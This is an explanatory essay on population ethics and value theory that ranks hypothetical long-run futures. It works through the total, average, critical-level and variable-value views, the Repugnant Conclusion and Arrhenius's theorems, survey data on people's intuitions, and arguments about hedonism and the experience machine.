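# Ranking long-run futures by the value they contain

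## What does it mean to say that one long-run future is better than another?

A long-run future is the whole course of events from now on, over millions or billions of years and perhaps across many galaxies. Humanity might die out within a century. It might live comfortably on Earth until the planet becomes uninhabitable, roughly a billion years from now. Or its descendants might settle distant stars and fill them with happy beings, or with lifeless objects such as paperclips. Philosophers who rank such futures judge each one by what it contains. They consider how many beings live in it, how well their lives go, how much those lives differ, and whether things like knowledge or wild nature add further value. Much of this work draws on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of beings exist.

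Any such ranking depends on an *axiology*, a theory of which things are good or bad in themselves and so of which outcomes are better than others. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) compares possible worlds, each a complete history of everything, that share our actual past and differ only after it. The question is then which continuation is best, and the old pessimist's question of whether life should ever have started is set aside. "Best" is meant impartially, not from any particular person's point of view.

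### Outcomes, acts and welfare

Something has *intrinsic value* if it is good in itself, and *instrumental value* if it is good for what it leads to. Instrumental value adds nothing to the value of an entire future, because the future already includes everything its parts lead to. For example, if a future contains medical research, the healthy lives that result are counted separately, so the research adds further value only if knowledge is good in itself. Only some axiologies include that claim.

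An axiology also needs a *value-bearer*, the unit whose value it counts, such as a life, an experience or a satisfied preference. On most views the central good is *welfare*, meaning how well a being's life or experience goes for that being. Hedonism is the theory that welfare consists of good conscious experience, minus the bad. On preference-satisfaction theories, welfare is getting what one wants. Objective list theories add goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, which improve a life beyond how it feels. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, points out that these theories mostly agree in practice for now, because money, health and education help people on all of them. A civilisation able to design new kinds of mind could create cases where the theories disagree, such as beings in permanent bliss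 who know nothing and have no friends.

Ranking outcomes is different from judging acts. Someone could think that a future in which a usurper seized power and founded a superb civilisation would be better than a mediocre, quarrelsome one, and still think the seizure wrong. Consequentialists would reject this combination of views, since they hold that the rightness of an act depends wholly on the value of its outcomes. But people can rank futures without being consequentialists. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) disclaims consequentialism, and suspects that even people who give outcomes no moral weight will need some substitute for "better", if only to say that a future with a trillion people under torture is worse than one with a billion who are mildly unhappy. Ranking futures doesn't require objective moral facts either. A reader who doubts that there are any can take "the better future"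 to mean the one they would prefer after ideal reflection. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), a working paper on the moral importance of the far future, also separates ranking from judging acts. It argues for a claim about which options are best, and argues in a separate section about what people ought to do.

### Reading quantities off gambles

A ranking alone shows which futures are better than others, but not by how much. It might place a small happy society above extinction and a galactic civilisation above both, without showing whether the small society is nearly as good as the galactic civilisation or barely better than extinction.

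Gambles can be used to measure how much better one future is than another. Forethought assigns extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future a value of 1. To find the value of a future F between these two, we compare F for certain with a gamble that yields a best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. F is better when *p* is close to 0, but the gamble improves as *p* rises, and the value of F is the *p* at which the two are equally good. So a future has value 0.5 if it is exactly as good as an even gamble between a best feasible future and extinction, and a *mostly-great future* is one with a value above 0.5. Futures worse than extinction have negative values. For example, a dystopia has value −1 if an even gamble between it and a best feasible future is exactly as good as extinction.

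The scale's two fixed points are extinction and a *best feasible future*. Extinction means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. A best feasible future is one as good as humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of how well they could go. The percentile is based on the estimates of a much better-informed observer. MacAskill deliberately keeps this benchmark fixed, because if it rose whenever prospects improved, the scale would not show the improvement. The benchmark also depends on one's moral view, so a hedonist and a lover of wilderness would assign a 1 to different futures.

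Setting the value of extinction at zero lets us calculate the expected value of humanity's future by multiplying the chance of survival by the expected value of the future given survival. With MacAskill's illustrative figures, an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best if we survive, the expected value is 0.08, or 8% of the value of the best future.

For the method to work, the ranking of prospects (sets of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each) must satisfy four conditions, which come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on expected utility:

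- Completeness: of any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, it stays better when both are diluted with the same chance of the same third thing.

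Continuity guarantees that the balancing probability exists. Independence lets us replace F, within a larger gamble, with the gamble that matches it. For example, if F has value 0.5, it is as good as an even gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. So if the alternative is extinction, a 40% chance of F must be as good as a 20% chance of the best feasible future.

These assumptions can all be disputed. MacAskill calls completeness "a very substantive assumption", and anyone who thinks that some goods are incomparable will reject it. People will reject continuity if they think that, once a decent future is secure, no chance of a better one could justify even the slightest risk of extinction.

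A further difficulty is that the gamble method may mix attitudes to risk with judgments of value. Two people might agree on everything that F and the best feasible future contain, and on how much better one is than the other. If one is cautious and demands a 70% chance of the best outcome before giving up F, while the other settles for 50%, the method has them assign F different values, though they seem to disagree only about risk. Mogensen raises a version of this problem, arguing that because the standard theorems derive a person's utilities from preferences over gambles, they cannot show that those utilities track some prior quantity of moral value. Forethought avoids the problem by defining value as whatever the gambles reveal. This definition is workable, but a low score may then reflect a willingness to take risks as much as a poor opinion of the future.

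The method is still useful for turning loose intuitions into claims that one can check. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay that Forethought published in January 2026, considers a peaceful society of a hundred billion very happy people. According to the essay, it is common sense that no possible future is good enough to justify giving up this society for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. That judgement implies that the society's value is above 0.001. This is a weaker commitment than it sounds, because the value could be 0.002 or 0.9.

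### How much room there is

How good the best feasible future could be depends partly on how much of the universe anyone can reach. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a signal that leaves Earth today at the speed of light can only reach places that now lie within 16.5 billion light years (Ord 2021, *The Edges of Our Universe*). Ord calls this sphere the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those currently observable. The number of stars is less certain, between 10^21 and 10^23, and Forethought uses 10^22. *A Map of the Universe*, an astronomy paper, independently estimates that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10^21 stars.

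These are upper limits. Ships travelling at only a tenth of the speed of light could reach about a thousandth as much matter, and other civilisations may have reached it first. The calculation also assumes the standard cosmological model, and would have to be redone if the universe's expansion turned out not to be accelerating. Delay makes much less difference. About three galaxies move permanently out of reach each year, which is one part in five billion of the total.

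Estimates of how many lives all this could support vary far more than the star counts do. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, which has about 10^13 stars. At ten billion biological humans per star, it could hold 10^23 people at a time. The figure is much higher if minds can run on computers. Bostrom assumes that machinery around one star could perform 10^42 operations per second and that a human brain needs at most 10^17. That would be enough for 10^25 simulated people per star, or about 10^38 lives per century across the supercluster.

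*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) extends the count to everything within reach, for as long as the stars shine. If one star in ten has a habitable planet, and each such planet is home to a billion people for a billion years, the total is around 10^35 human lives. If computers powered by captured starlight run simulated people, it is at least 10^58. The total therefore changes by 23 orders of magnitude depending on whether simulated people are possible and whether their lives count, but by only about two depending on the number of stars. Both figures also rest on the assumption that value comes in human-sized lives. In a discussion of the passage on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that an advanced society might resemble a swarm, with no clear individuals to count.

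### Value as an area under a curve

Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, offers a way to picture the value of a future as it accumulates. Put time on the horizontal axis, and on the vertical axis the value that humanity is realising at each moment, *v*(*t*). If humanity lasts until time *τ*, the value of its future is the area under the curve:

V = ∫ *v*(*t*) d*t* from 0 to *τ* = (average value per year) × (duration in years)

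For a classical utilitarian, the height of the curve at a given moment is the happiness occurring then minus the suffering. Other theories of value can include other things, such as art, knowledge, the environment, or a penalty for inequality at the time. The total value of a future is its duration multiplied by the curve's average height. If humanity lasted a million more centuries, and the average century were a thousand times as good as the present one, the future would be worth a billion times as much as the present century. Ord does not discount later value, so happiness a million years from now counts as much as happiness today.

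The picture assumes that value can be added up, at least roughly, and that it can be assigned to particular periods, so that each period contributes its own amount regardless of what happens in the others. A fair range of theories meet both conditions, including those that add up total welfare and those that take the average welfare of the people alive at each moment and add that up over time. Theories that rank futures by the average welfare of everyone who will ever live do not, because the value of a happy century then depends on how happy all the other centuries are. Theories on which variety across the whole of history matters also fail, since a way of life that adds something new in one era may be repetition in another.

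The area under Ord's curve can differ from a value inferred from choices between gambles. The two match, up to the choice of units, only for someone who is neutral about risk and so would trade a guaranteed area for an even chance of twice that area or nothing. The dispute over whether value keeps growing in proportion to resources or levels off at some limit is about this kind of trade.

### Seven example futures

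The theories in later sections are easier to compare on fixed cases, so this section describes seven futures. Common-sense utopia comes from Forethought, while the other six, and all the figures, are invented for this comparison. Every life lasts a century. Welfare is measured on a scale where 0 is a life with no net good or bad in it, 1 is a life barely worth living, and 100 is unbroken bliss. The scores are based on hedonism, so someone who holds an objective-list theory of welfare would want to change some of them. Five of the futures use the resources of all 10^22 reachable stars. In three of those, each star supports ten billion beings at a time for a billion years, which makes 10^39 lives.

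In *the empty future*, humanity dies out painlessly this century and nothing that can feel ever lives again. This is stricter than extinction as defined above, which could leave other animals alive for a billion years or more.

*Common-sense utopia* is a future that lasts a billion years, with a hundred billion people alive at any one time. They live on Earth or elsewhere, as they prefer, and all are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm anyone. They have many cultures to choose from, science advances, bargaining has replaced war, and Earth is a natural paradise where animals suffer very little.

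In *the mindless paperclip future*, humanity comes to a painless end, and automated industry then spreads to every reachable star and turns the material there into paperclips. Making paperclips is a *trivial objective*, meaning that fulfilling it seems to have little or no value in itself. Nothing in this future has any experiences.

*The conscious paperclip future* has the same aim and reach, but its workers are conscious. They come in ten standard designs, want nothing except more paperclips, and feel a steady, mild contentment as the paperclips pile up.

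*The uniform bliss future* consists of copies of a single life, the most intensely happy one its designers could find. Each copy lasts a century and is blissful throughout, without knowledge, friends or projects.

*The varied future* contains as many lives as the uniform bliss future, divided equally among a trillion kinds, from villagers on quiet planets to minds unlike any that exist today. These beings make discoveries, create art and form friendships. Their lives are excellent, though on average a little less happy than the copies', because many kinds are not built for happiness alone.

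*The barely-good future* supports a thousand times as many lives by using few resources to sustain each one. Its people live for a century, with slightly more pleasure than tedium and discomfort. They have as many ways of life as people in common-sense utopia.

| Future | Lives | Average welfare per life | Kinds of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | none | 0 |
| Common-sense utopia | 10^18 | 80 | 10,000 |
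| Mindless paperclip | 0 | none | 0 |
| Conscious paperclip | 10^39 | 10 | 10 |
| Uniform bliss | 10^39 | 100 | 1 |
| Varied | 10^39 | 80 | 10^12 |
| Barely-good | 10^42 | 1 | 10,000 |

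## How much better do more happy lives make a future?

The barely-good future contains ten times as much welfare as the uniform bliss future, but each person in it has only a hundredth as much. To rank the two, we need to know how a future's value depends on both the number of lives and their quality. The answer also affects how bad extinction would be. Mogensen notes that a common explanation for why extinction would be so terrible is that so many flourishing lives would never be lived, and that this explanation depends on extra lives having value.

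### Four views

Let N be the number of lives in a future and Q their average welfare. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, surveys the main theories, and four of them need little more than these two numbers:

- Total view: V = N × Q.
- Average view: V = Q.
- Critical-level view: V = N × (Q − c). Adding a life makes things better only if its welfare is above the critical level c, which is usually positive.
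- Variable-value view: V = Q × g(N), where g rises with N, but more and more slowly, and never passes a fixed limit.

Calculating figures for the last two requires choosing c and g. The table below uses c = 5 and g(N) = NK/(N + K), where K is a trillion. This g is close to N when the population is far below a trillion, and close to a trillion when it is far above.

| Future | Total | Average | Critical-level | Variable-value |
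|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia | 8 × 10^19 | 80 | 7.5 × 10^19 | 8 × 10^13 |
| Uniform bliss | 10^41 | 100 | 9.5 × 10^40 | 10^14 |
| Barely-good | 10^42 | 1 | −4 × 10^42 | 10^12 |

On the total view, the barely-good future ranks first and common-sense utopia ranks last by a very wide margin. On the other three views, the uniform bliss future ranks first, common-sense utopia second and the barely-good future last, but the gaps differ enormously. Common-sense utopia is four-fifths as good as uniform bliss on the average view. On the critical-level view, it is worth almost nothing by comparison, and the barely-good future is far worse than the empty one, which scores 0.

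These results depend on the constants. If c is below about 0.9, the barely-good future comes first on the critical-level view, as it does on the total view (the case where c = 0). On the variable-value view, the barely-good future ranks above common-sense utopia if K is above about 8 × 10^19, and above uniform bliss too if K is above about 1.1 × 10^41. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) point out in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that a variable-value view can stay as close as one likes to the total view up to any population size. The belief that extra lives matter less and less therefore implies very little about astronomical futures unless it specifies where the levelling off happens.

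Each view has a well-known unwelcome implication. The total view implies that for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Derek Parfit named this the *Repugnant Conclusion* in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Ranking the barely-good future first is an example of it.

The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it makes a universe containing one blissful person exactly as good as the whole uniform bliss future. It also implies what Greaves calls the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding miserable people can be better than adding happy ones. Adding 10^18 people with welfare 40 to common-sense utopia lowers the average from 80 to 60. Adding 10^16 people in unbroken agony, at −100, instead lowers it only to about 78, so on the average view we should prefer adding the people in agony. Variable-value views of the kind in the table share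 this problem because they behave like the average view when populations are large.

The critical-level view has its own version of this result. With c = 5, a future of 10^40 lives of unbroken agony scores about −10^42, which is higher than the score of the barely-good future, even though every life in the barely-good future is worth living. Lowering c makes this less extreme but brings back something close to the Repugnant Conclusion. Even at c = 5, a future of 10^41 people with welfare 6 beats uniform bliss.

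### The Mere Addition Paradox

It might seem that the Repugnant Conclusion is a problem only for people who add up welfare. Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox reaches it from premises that don't mention totals. *Population Ethics*, an online introduction to the subject, gives a version that we can fill in with figures, starting from common-sense utopia:

1. Call common-sense utopia A. It has 10^18 people with welfare 80. Now add another 10^18 people with welfare 40, whose existence costs the first group nothing, and call the result A+. Everyone in A is as well off as before, and the new people have good lives. So A+ seems no worse than A.
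2. Now compare A+ with B, in which the same number of people all have welfare 61. Average welfare in A+ is 60. B has more welfare in total, more on average, and no inequality, so B seems better than A+.
3. If B is better than A+, and A+ is no worse than A, then B is better than A.

We can then repeat these steps, starting from B. After sixteen rounds in the same proportions, there are about 6.6 × 10^22 people, each with welfare of about 1. By the same reasoning, this population is better than common-sense utopia.

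Anyone who resists the conclusion has to reject a step. Supporters of the average view reject step 1 in the first round, since the new people pull the average down. On a critical-level view with c = 5, the argument works for the first eight rounds but fails in the ninth, which adds people with welfare of about 4.6, below c. Rejecting step 1 is difficult because it requires explaining how the outcome got worse when nobody is worse off and the extra people are, if anything, glad to be alive.

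Step 2 is harder to reject. Greaves describes Geometrism, a theory the philosopher Theodore Sider devised as a counterexample, not as a serious proposal. It ranks people with good lives from best off to worst off and gives each one less weight than the one before, so the total value of lives at a given level stays below a fixed limit, however many there are. On this theory, mere additions never make things worse, and the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't follow. But the best-off people count most. If Jim has 100 and Bob has 20, moving 40 from Jim to Bob makes the outcome worse, even if both then gain a little. Geometrism therefore treats inequality as a positive good, which hardly anyone accepts, even though many people think equality has no value in itself.

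Step 3 assumes that the three outcomes can be placed in a single order. Larry Temkin and others question this, arguing that how two outcomes compare may depend on which other options are available. B might be worse than A when those are the only two options, even though B is better than A+ and A+ is no worse than A. This may be defensible as an account of choice, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rank whole futures, because there would no longer be a single ranking.

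Another way to reject step 3 is to say that some outcomes are incomparable. On critical-range views, adding lives within a band of low welfare makes an outcome neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. If the band runs from 0 to 5 and the added lives fall within it, A+ is "no worse" than A only because the two can't be compared, so it no longer follows that B is better than A. According to *Population Ethics*, these views can avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion. However, they also make the barely-good future incomparable with common-sense utopia, which most people who find the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant think is plainly better.

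A more radical response is that adding happy people has no value. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour "making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". John Broome showed that the simplest version of this view fails. If adding a person with welfare 5 and adding the same person with welfare 100 would each leave the world exactly as good as it was, the two resulting worlds must be equally good, but the second is clearly better. Greaves reviews subtler versions, which tend either to make the ranking depend on the available options or to leave most futures incomparable.

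### Arrhenius's theorems and the replies to them

Parfit hoped that someone would find a theory without any of these faults. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems which suggest that nobody will. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000) shows that any ranking based on welfare alone that meets three reasonable conditions must have at least one of three counterintuitive implications. In each of his later theorems, Arrhenius similarly takes several conditions that look hard to deny, such as avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion, avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion and not favouring inequality, and proves that no ranking can meet them all.

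Some of the theorems go further than the Mere Addition Paradox because they don't need its most disputed step, the claim about added happy lives. Greaves points out that Arrhenius's third, fourth and sixth theorems replace that claim with a ban on sadistic rankings. So someone who accepts that A+ is worse than A still has a problem. Arrhenius has also weakened the condition that rules out the Repugnant Conclusion. *The very repugnant conclusion* (2003) shows that the contradiction remains even if a theory only has to avoid a worse version, in which the larger population also includes people in misery.

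The theorems prove that the conditions conflict, but not which condition is false. Greaves notes that every theorem assumes that the Repugnant Conclusion, or some close relative, is unacceptable, and that the total view meets all the other conditions. Accepting the conclusion therefore resolves the conflict in all the theorems, and a growing number of philosophers do accept it.

People who accept that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, happier one usually also explain why this looks so bad. People are poor at imagining very large numbers and at seeing how small amounts add up. They may picture a life barely worth living as a grim one, though by definition the person living it has reason to be glad of it. They may also imagine having to live in one of the two populations, and choose the one where each person is better off.

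The point about large numbers is weaker than it looks, because the barely-good future has only a thousand lives with welfare 1 for every blissful life in the uniform bliss future. Anyone can picture a thousand people, so someone who would still prefer the one blissful life isn't being misled by astronomical figures. The point about grim lives is more persuasive, since it is hard to keep imagining a barely good life without starting to imagine a bad one.

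Others suggest that some lives are so much better than others that no number of the lesser kind could outweigh them. One life with welfare 80, for example, might be worth more than any number with welfare 1. Tarsney and Thomas note that such views can avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion. But if a series of tiny reductions can take welfare from 80 to 1, then at some point in the series, no increase in the number of lives could make up for a tiny reduction in the welfare of each. Some defenders reply that welfare doesn't come in such fine gradations.

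An essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering rejects the idea that population ethics has no satisfactory theory. It points out that most of Arrhenius's theorems assume that gains to people who are already doing well can carry some weight against harms to others. Those theorems aren't a problem for people who reject this assumption because they think happiness can't outweigh someone else's suffering.

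Valuing other things besides welfare doesn't remove the problem. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) argue in *The Repugnant Conclusion* that it arises for any moral theory that gives weight to welfare, not only for utilitarianism. Some theorists still hope that valuing variety will help.

In 2021 twenty-nine researchers, including Zuber and Venkatesh, published a joint statement, *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* They argue that the Repugnant Conclusion receives too much attention, that avoiding it should no longer be the central goal of research in population ethics, and that a theory that implies it may still be acceptable. The signers, who include Broome, Greaves, Ord and MacAskill, disagree about whether the conclusion is true. Some accept it, some are unsure, and some think it makes no sense. The statement therefore doesn't settle whether the barely-good future is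 better than uniform bliss, but it does mean that, among specialists, showing that the total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion is no longer enough to dismiss it.

### Do past lives and distant lives matter?

The figures so far leave out everyone who has already lived. This makes no difference on the total and critical-level views, because they satisfy *separability*, the principle that beings who are the same in both outcomes don't affect which outcome is better. If X and Y are two possible populations and Z is a population that exists either way, X and Z together are better than Y and Z together exactly when X is better than Y.

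The average and variable-value views violate separability, and Parfit used ancient Egypt to show why that is odd. If archaeologists discovered that the ancient Egyptians were much happier than anyone had thought, the average over all of history would be higher than we believed, and a child we expected to raise it might lower it instead. On the average view, Egyptology would therefore be relevant to whether it is good to have children.

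One reply is to count only the lives that our choices could affect, which excludes the past. Tarsney and Thomas object that two people who both follow this rule can needlessly work against each other. In their example, the first chooser, here called Ann, creates either one person with welfare 0, who dies before Ben chooses, or one person with welfare −1, who lives on. Ben then creates either three people with welfare 5 or one with welfare 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben creates the one at 6, because the dead person no longer counts for Ben. If Ann creates the person at −1, Ben creates the three at 5, which makes the average 3.5 rather than 2.5. Ann foresees this. The average among the people Ann counts is 3.5 if Ann creates the person at −1 and only 3 if Ann creates the person at 0, so Ann creates the unhappy person, even though both Ann and Ben would have preferred the person at 0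 followed by the three at 5.

If the average view does include everyone, its implications change in a surprising way. Suppose N lives with average welfare *a* exist whatever we do, and we add *n* lives with average welfare *w*. The average changes by

(N*a* + *nw*)/(N + *n*) − *a* = *n*(*w* − *a*)/(N + *n*)

When *N* is much larger than *n*, the denominator is nearly the same for every option, so the best option is the one with the largest *n*(*w* − *a*). This is the formula for the critical-level view, with the critical level set at *a*. The average view then ranks options as if it added up how far each life is above or below the background average. Tarsney and Thomas prove this, and also that variable-value views converge on the same critical-level view as the background population grows.

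They also estimate that the background includes at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals that have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and at least 5 × 10^20 vertebrates that have lived in the past 500 million years. Most were small animals that died young, so their average welfare was probably close to zero and perhaps negative.

These numbers are large enough to change the ranking of the example futures. If we include all vertebrates, with average welfare 0, common-sense utopia raises the all-time average only to 0.16, because the animals outnumber its people five hundred to one. The barely-good future has so many people that the animals hardly affect its average, which stays at about 1. The average view therefore ranks the barely-good future above common-sense utopia. Tarsney and Thomas call the general result Repugnant Addition, and it undermines a main reason for adopting the average view. If only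 mammals count, common-sense utopia has an average of about 48 and still ranks higher. If mammals count in proportion to their lifespan and number of cortical neurons, the background population shrinks to about 10^13, and the average is almost 80 again. The average view thus makes the choice between these futures depend on whether prehistoric fish had feelings, which is strange.

Earth's past contains too few lives to change how uniform bliss compares with the barely-good future. Changing that comparison would take more than about 10^41 background lives with average welfare 0, which could only come from elsewhere in the universe. Nobody knows whether there are other civilisations that spread through space. The universe appears to be at least 100 times as large as the part we can reach, so if such civilisations are common, at least 99% of them are beyond our influence. If they exist and their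 members have average welfare of 80, then on the average view adding common-sense utopia would be neither good nor bad, and the barely-good future would be worse than extinction. If their members are mostly miserable, almost any human future would be an improvement.

On the average view, the size of the background population also affects how much survival matters. Tarsney and Thomas suppose that ten billion people with welfare 1 can make sacrifices to reduce a 50% risk of catastrophe, and that survival would bring 10^17 future people with welfare 2. They ask how much present welfare it would be worth giving up to cut the risk by one in a hundred million. On the average view, the amount is 0.00000002 per person with no background population, about 0.00004 with 10^13 background lives at welfare 0, and about 0.2, a fifth of each person's welfare, with 10^20. The critical-level view with c =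 0 also gives about 0.2.

People often adopt the average view to keep the size of the future from dominating everything else, but it does this only if the background population is small. For a future of 10^39 lives, size would count in full only if the background included other civilisations. Even so, past animals alone are enough to make survival worth large sacrifices, provided future lives are better than theirs were.

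### What survey participants prefer

The arguments above rely heavily on what seems obvious, mostly to philosophers. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports what other people thought in nine online experiments with 5,776 participants recruited in the United States. The experiments usually described welfare on a scale from −100 to +100.

Few participants seemed to share Narveson's neutrality. In one study, 157 people imagined a world of a million people at happiness level 0 and rated how adding one person would change it, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no difference. Adding someone at +100 scored 5.06 on average, and adding someone at −100 scored 3.08. In a follow-up with 369 people, adding a happy person to an empty world scored 5.64, and adding one to a world of ten billion scored 4.74. The lower score for the larger world fits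 a variable-value view, but it also fits the average view, since one person barely changes the average of ten billion.

In an experiment with 789 people, about half compared happy civilisations that differed only in size, and they preferred larger populations only up to a point. They preferred 10,000 people to 1,000 (5.12 out of 7, where 4 is no preference), but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion (3.71). The median ideal size was 1.5 million. The instructions ruled out overcrowding and resource shortages, but some participants' comments show that they worried about overcrowding anyway, so the median may not reflect only their judgements about value.

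People usually preferred a smaller, happier population to a larger, less happy one. In another experiment, 213 people compared a thousand people at +100 with larger populations at lower levels of happiness. They preferred 100,000 people at +90 to the thousand, were roughly indifferent when the larger population was at +70, and preferred the thousand when it was at +50. They still preferred the thousand when the population at +50 was raised to a billion. A further 248 people judged unhappy populations. Across both groups of participants, those told to reflect carefully gave more weight to total welfare than those told to follow their gut, but the effect was small.

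The last experiment, with 482 people, tested step 1 of the Mere Addition Paradox almost directly. About half the participants compared a thousand people at +100 with the same thousand plus another thousand at +10, living so far apart that they would never meet. On average they preferred the smaller population, as supporters of the average view would. The other half judged unhappy populations. On average they thought that a population of a thousand people at −100 became better when another thousand were added at −90, which is near-total agony. But when asked in general terms, this group said it would be bad for unhappy people to come into existence, even if they were less unhappy than the average.

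So step 1 is less obvious to some people than it is to many philosophers. But people seem to reject it because they focus on averages, and that focus also seems to lead them to welcome extra misery, which few would defend on reflection. Some participants may also have struggled with the arithmetic. In a study where the two populations had equal total welfare, only 47% of participants could say so when asked, though those who got every check question right showed the same pattern. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, judges the statistics valid, but notes that framing effects are hard to avoid in such surveys and that some results seem to contradict each other.

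## Which things besides welfare could make a future better?

The uniform bliss future ranked first or second on all four views in the last section's table. Its scores assumed hedonism, and people who think a life needs more than pleasure would score it lower. Others think a future can be better without being better for anyone, for example because it contains beauty or wild nature.

### What bliss is worth on each theory of welfare

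Forethought imagines a future filled with "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss who have no meaningful autonomy and never grow. For a hedonist, this is close to the best possible future, and a civilisation of striving, learning and friendship might waste most of the resources that could have supported such beings. On an objective-list theory, these beings' lives might lack almost everything of value.

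How much value the blissful copies lack depends on how the goods on the list are weighted and combined. Suppose that pleasure, knowledge, friendship and achievement can each contribute up to 25 points to a life. A blissful copy, which has only pleasure, then scores 25. A life in the varied future that achieves 80% of each good scores 80, so uniform bliss is worth about 31% as much as the varied future. Uniform bliss would lack nearly all of that value only if pleasure had a much smaller weight or were worth little without the other goods.

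Preference-satisfaction theories could give almost any answer about how good the copies' lives are, because the designers decide what the copies want. A copy that wants only to keep feeling as it does has everything it wants, and one that wants nothing has no preferences to satisfy. A copy that longs for friends has a poor life on these theories, however pleasant it feels.

*Value Theory* (Hurka 2014), a survey of the subject, describes two versions of the desire theory. On the first, it is good that a desire exists and is satisfied. This implies that people should form intense desires that are bound to be satisfied, such as the desire that two plus two equal four. The implication matters little for people, but a civilisation that designs minds could fill galaxies with beings who intensely want arithmetic to be true. On the second version, which most desire theorists hold, the thing desired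 is good, but only on the condition that someone desires it. This avoids the absurd result, but it gives no guidance about which basic desires to create, which the designers would need to know.

### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism is a thought experiment that Robert Nozick published in 1974. In it, a machine can give you any experience you like. You would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and you wouldn't remember having plugged in. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and took this to show that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

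Most people value reality, but it doesn't follow that reality is valuable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the more convincing version of the argument is that reality's value best explains why so many people value it. Hedonists have therefore looked for other explanations.

When Dan Weijers put Nozick's experience machine to 79 people, 84% refused to plug in, but about a third of those who refused seemed to ignore part of the description, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others said they had responsibilities to their families, which is a moral reason to refuse, not a reason to think the machine would be bad for them.

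Another explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they had always been in a machine and could now leave. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that 87% would stay if their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50% if they were really millionaires in Monaco. The Encyclopedia cites the finding that only 13% chose reality as evidence for the bias, but this figure matches the prison version, where the misery outside is reason enough to stay. The Monaco result is better evidence, since far fewer than half of people agree to plug in when they start outside. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, suggests that risk aversion may also influence the choice.

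Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. Of 82 people, about 55% said Boris should choose the machine. But Rowland points out that Boris's life in the machine would be much more enjoyable, so someone could value reality and still think the extra pleasure outweighs it. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose the real one.

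The Encyclopedia objects that Rowland's participants had no way to answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had anticipated this and had participants explain their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. A stronger hedonist reply is that participants give up nothing by choosing the real life in Rowland's version. Anyone slightly unsure about hedonism has a reason to choose it just in case, so the result can't show how much reality matters to them.

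The experiments suggest that most people give reality some weight, but that many would trade it for enough pleasure. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, argues that people's answers reflect such trade-offs and aren't direct judgements about what is good for someone. If so, the ranking of futures depends on how much pleasure people would give up. The copies in the uniform bliss future are only 20 points happier than the average person in the varied future. Unlike Nozick's users, they don't even seem to themselves to have friends and achievements. Status quo bias should also matter less here, because neither population exists yet.

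Some hedonists, such as Bramble in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, argue instead from the principle that nothing can benefit or harm a being unless it affects what its experiences are like. Critics answer with Shelly Kagan's example of a businessman who dies believing that his family loved him and his colleagues respected him, when all of them were deceiving him. Most people think his life went worse than an identical-feeling life in which the love and respect were real, but Bramble's principle implies that it didn't. Even if the principle is true, it only limits what can be good *for* someone, so it leaves open whether a future could be better without being better for anybody.

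### Moore's two worlds and Ross's pairs

The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that nobody would consider it rational to create beauty in nature that no one could ever contemplate. The philosopher G. E. Moore replied in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), by describing two worlds that nobody has ever lived in or ever could. One has mountains, rivers, sunsets and whatever else we most admire, combined so that nothing jars. The other is a single heap of filth. Moore thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, and believed we would even have a duty to produce it if we could achieve nothing better. If he was right, beauty also adds value to worlds that do have observers, beyond their enjoyment of it.

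But we can't picture the two worlds without, in a sense, looking at them, so the pleasure of imagining one and the disgust of imagining the other may explain the whole preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* (2005) notes that Moore himself, later in the same book, allowed unseen beauty little value at most, and that his *Ethics* (1912) treats every intrinsic good as involving consciousness. If unseen beauty does count, the empty future and the mindless paperclip future could differ in value, though neither contains any welfare.

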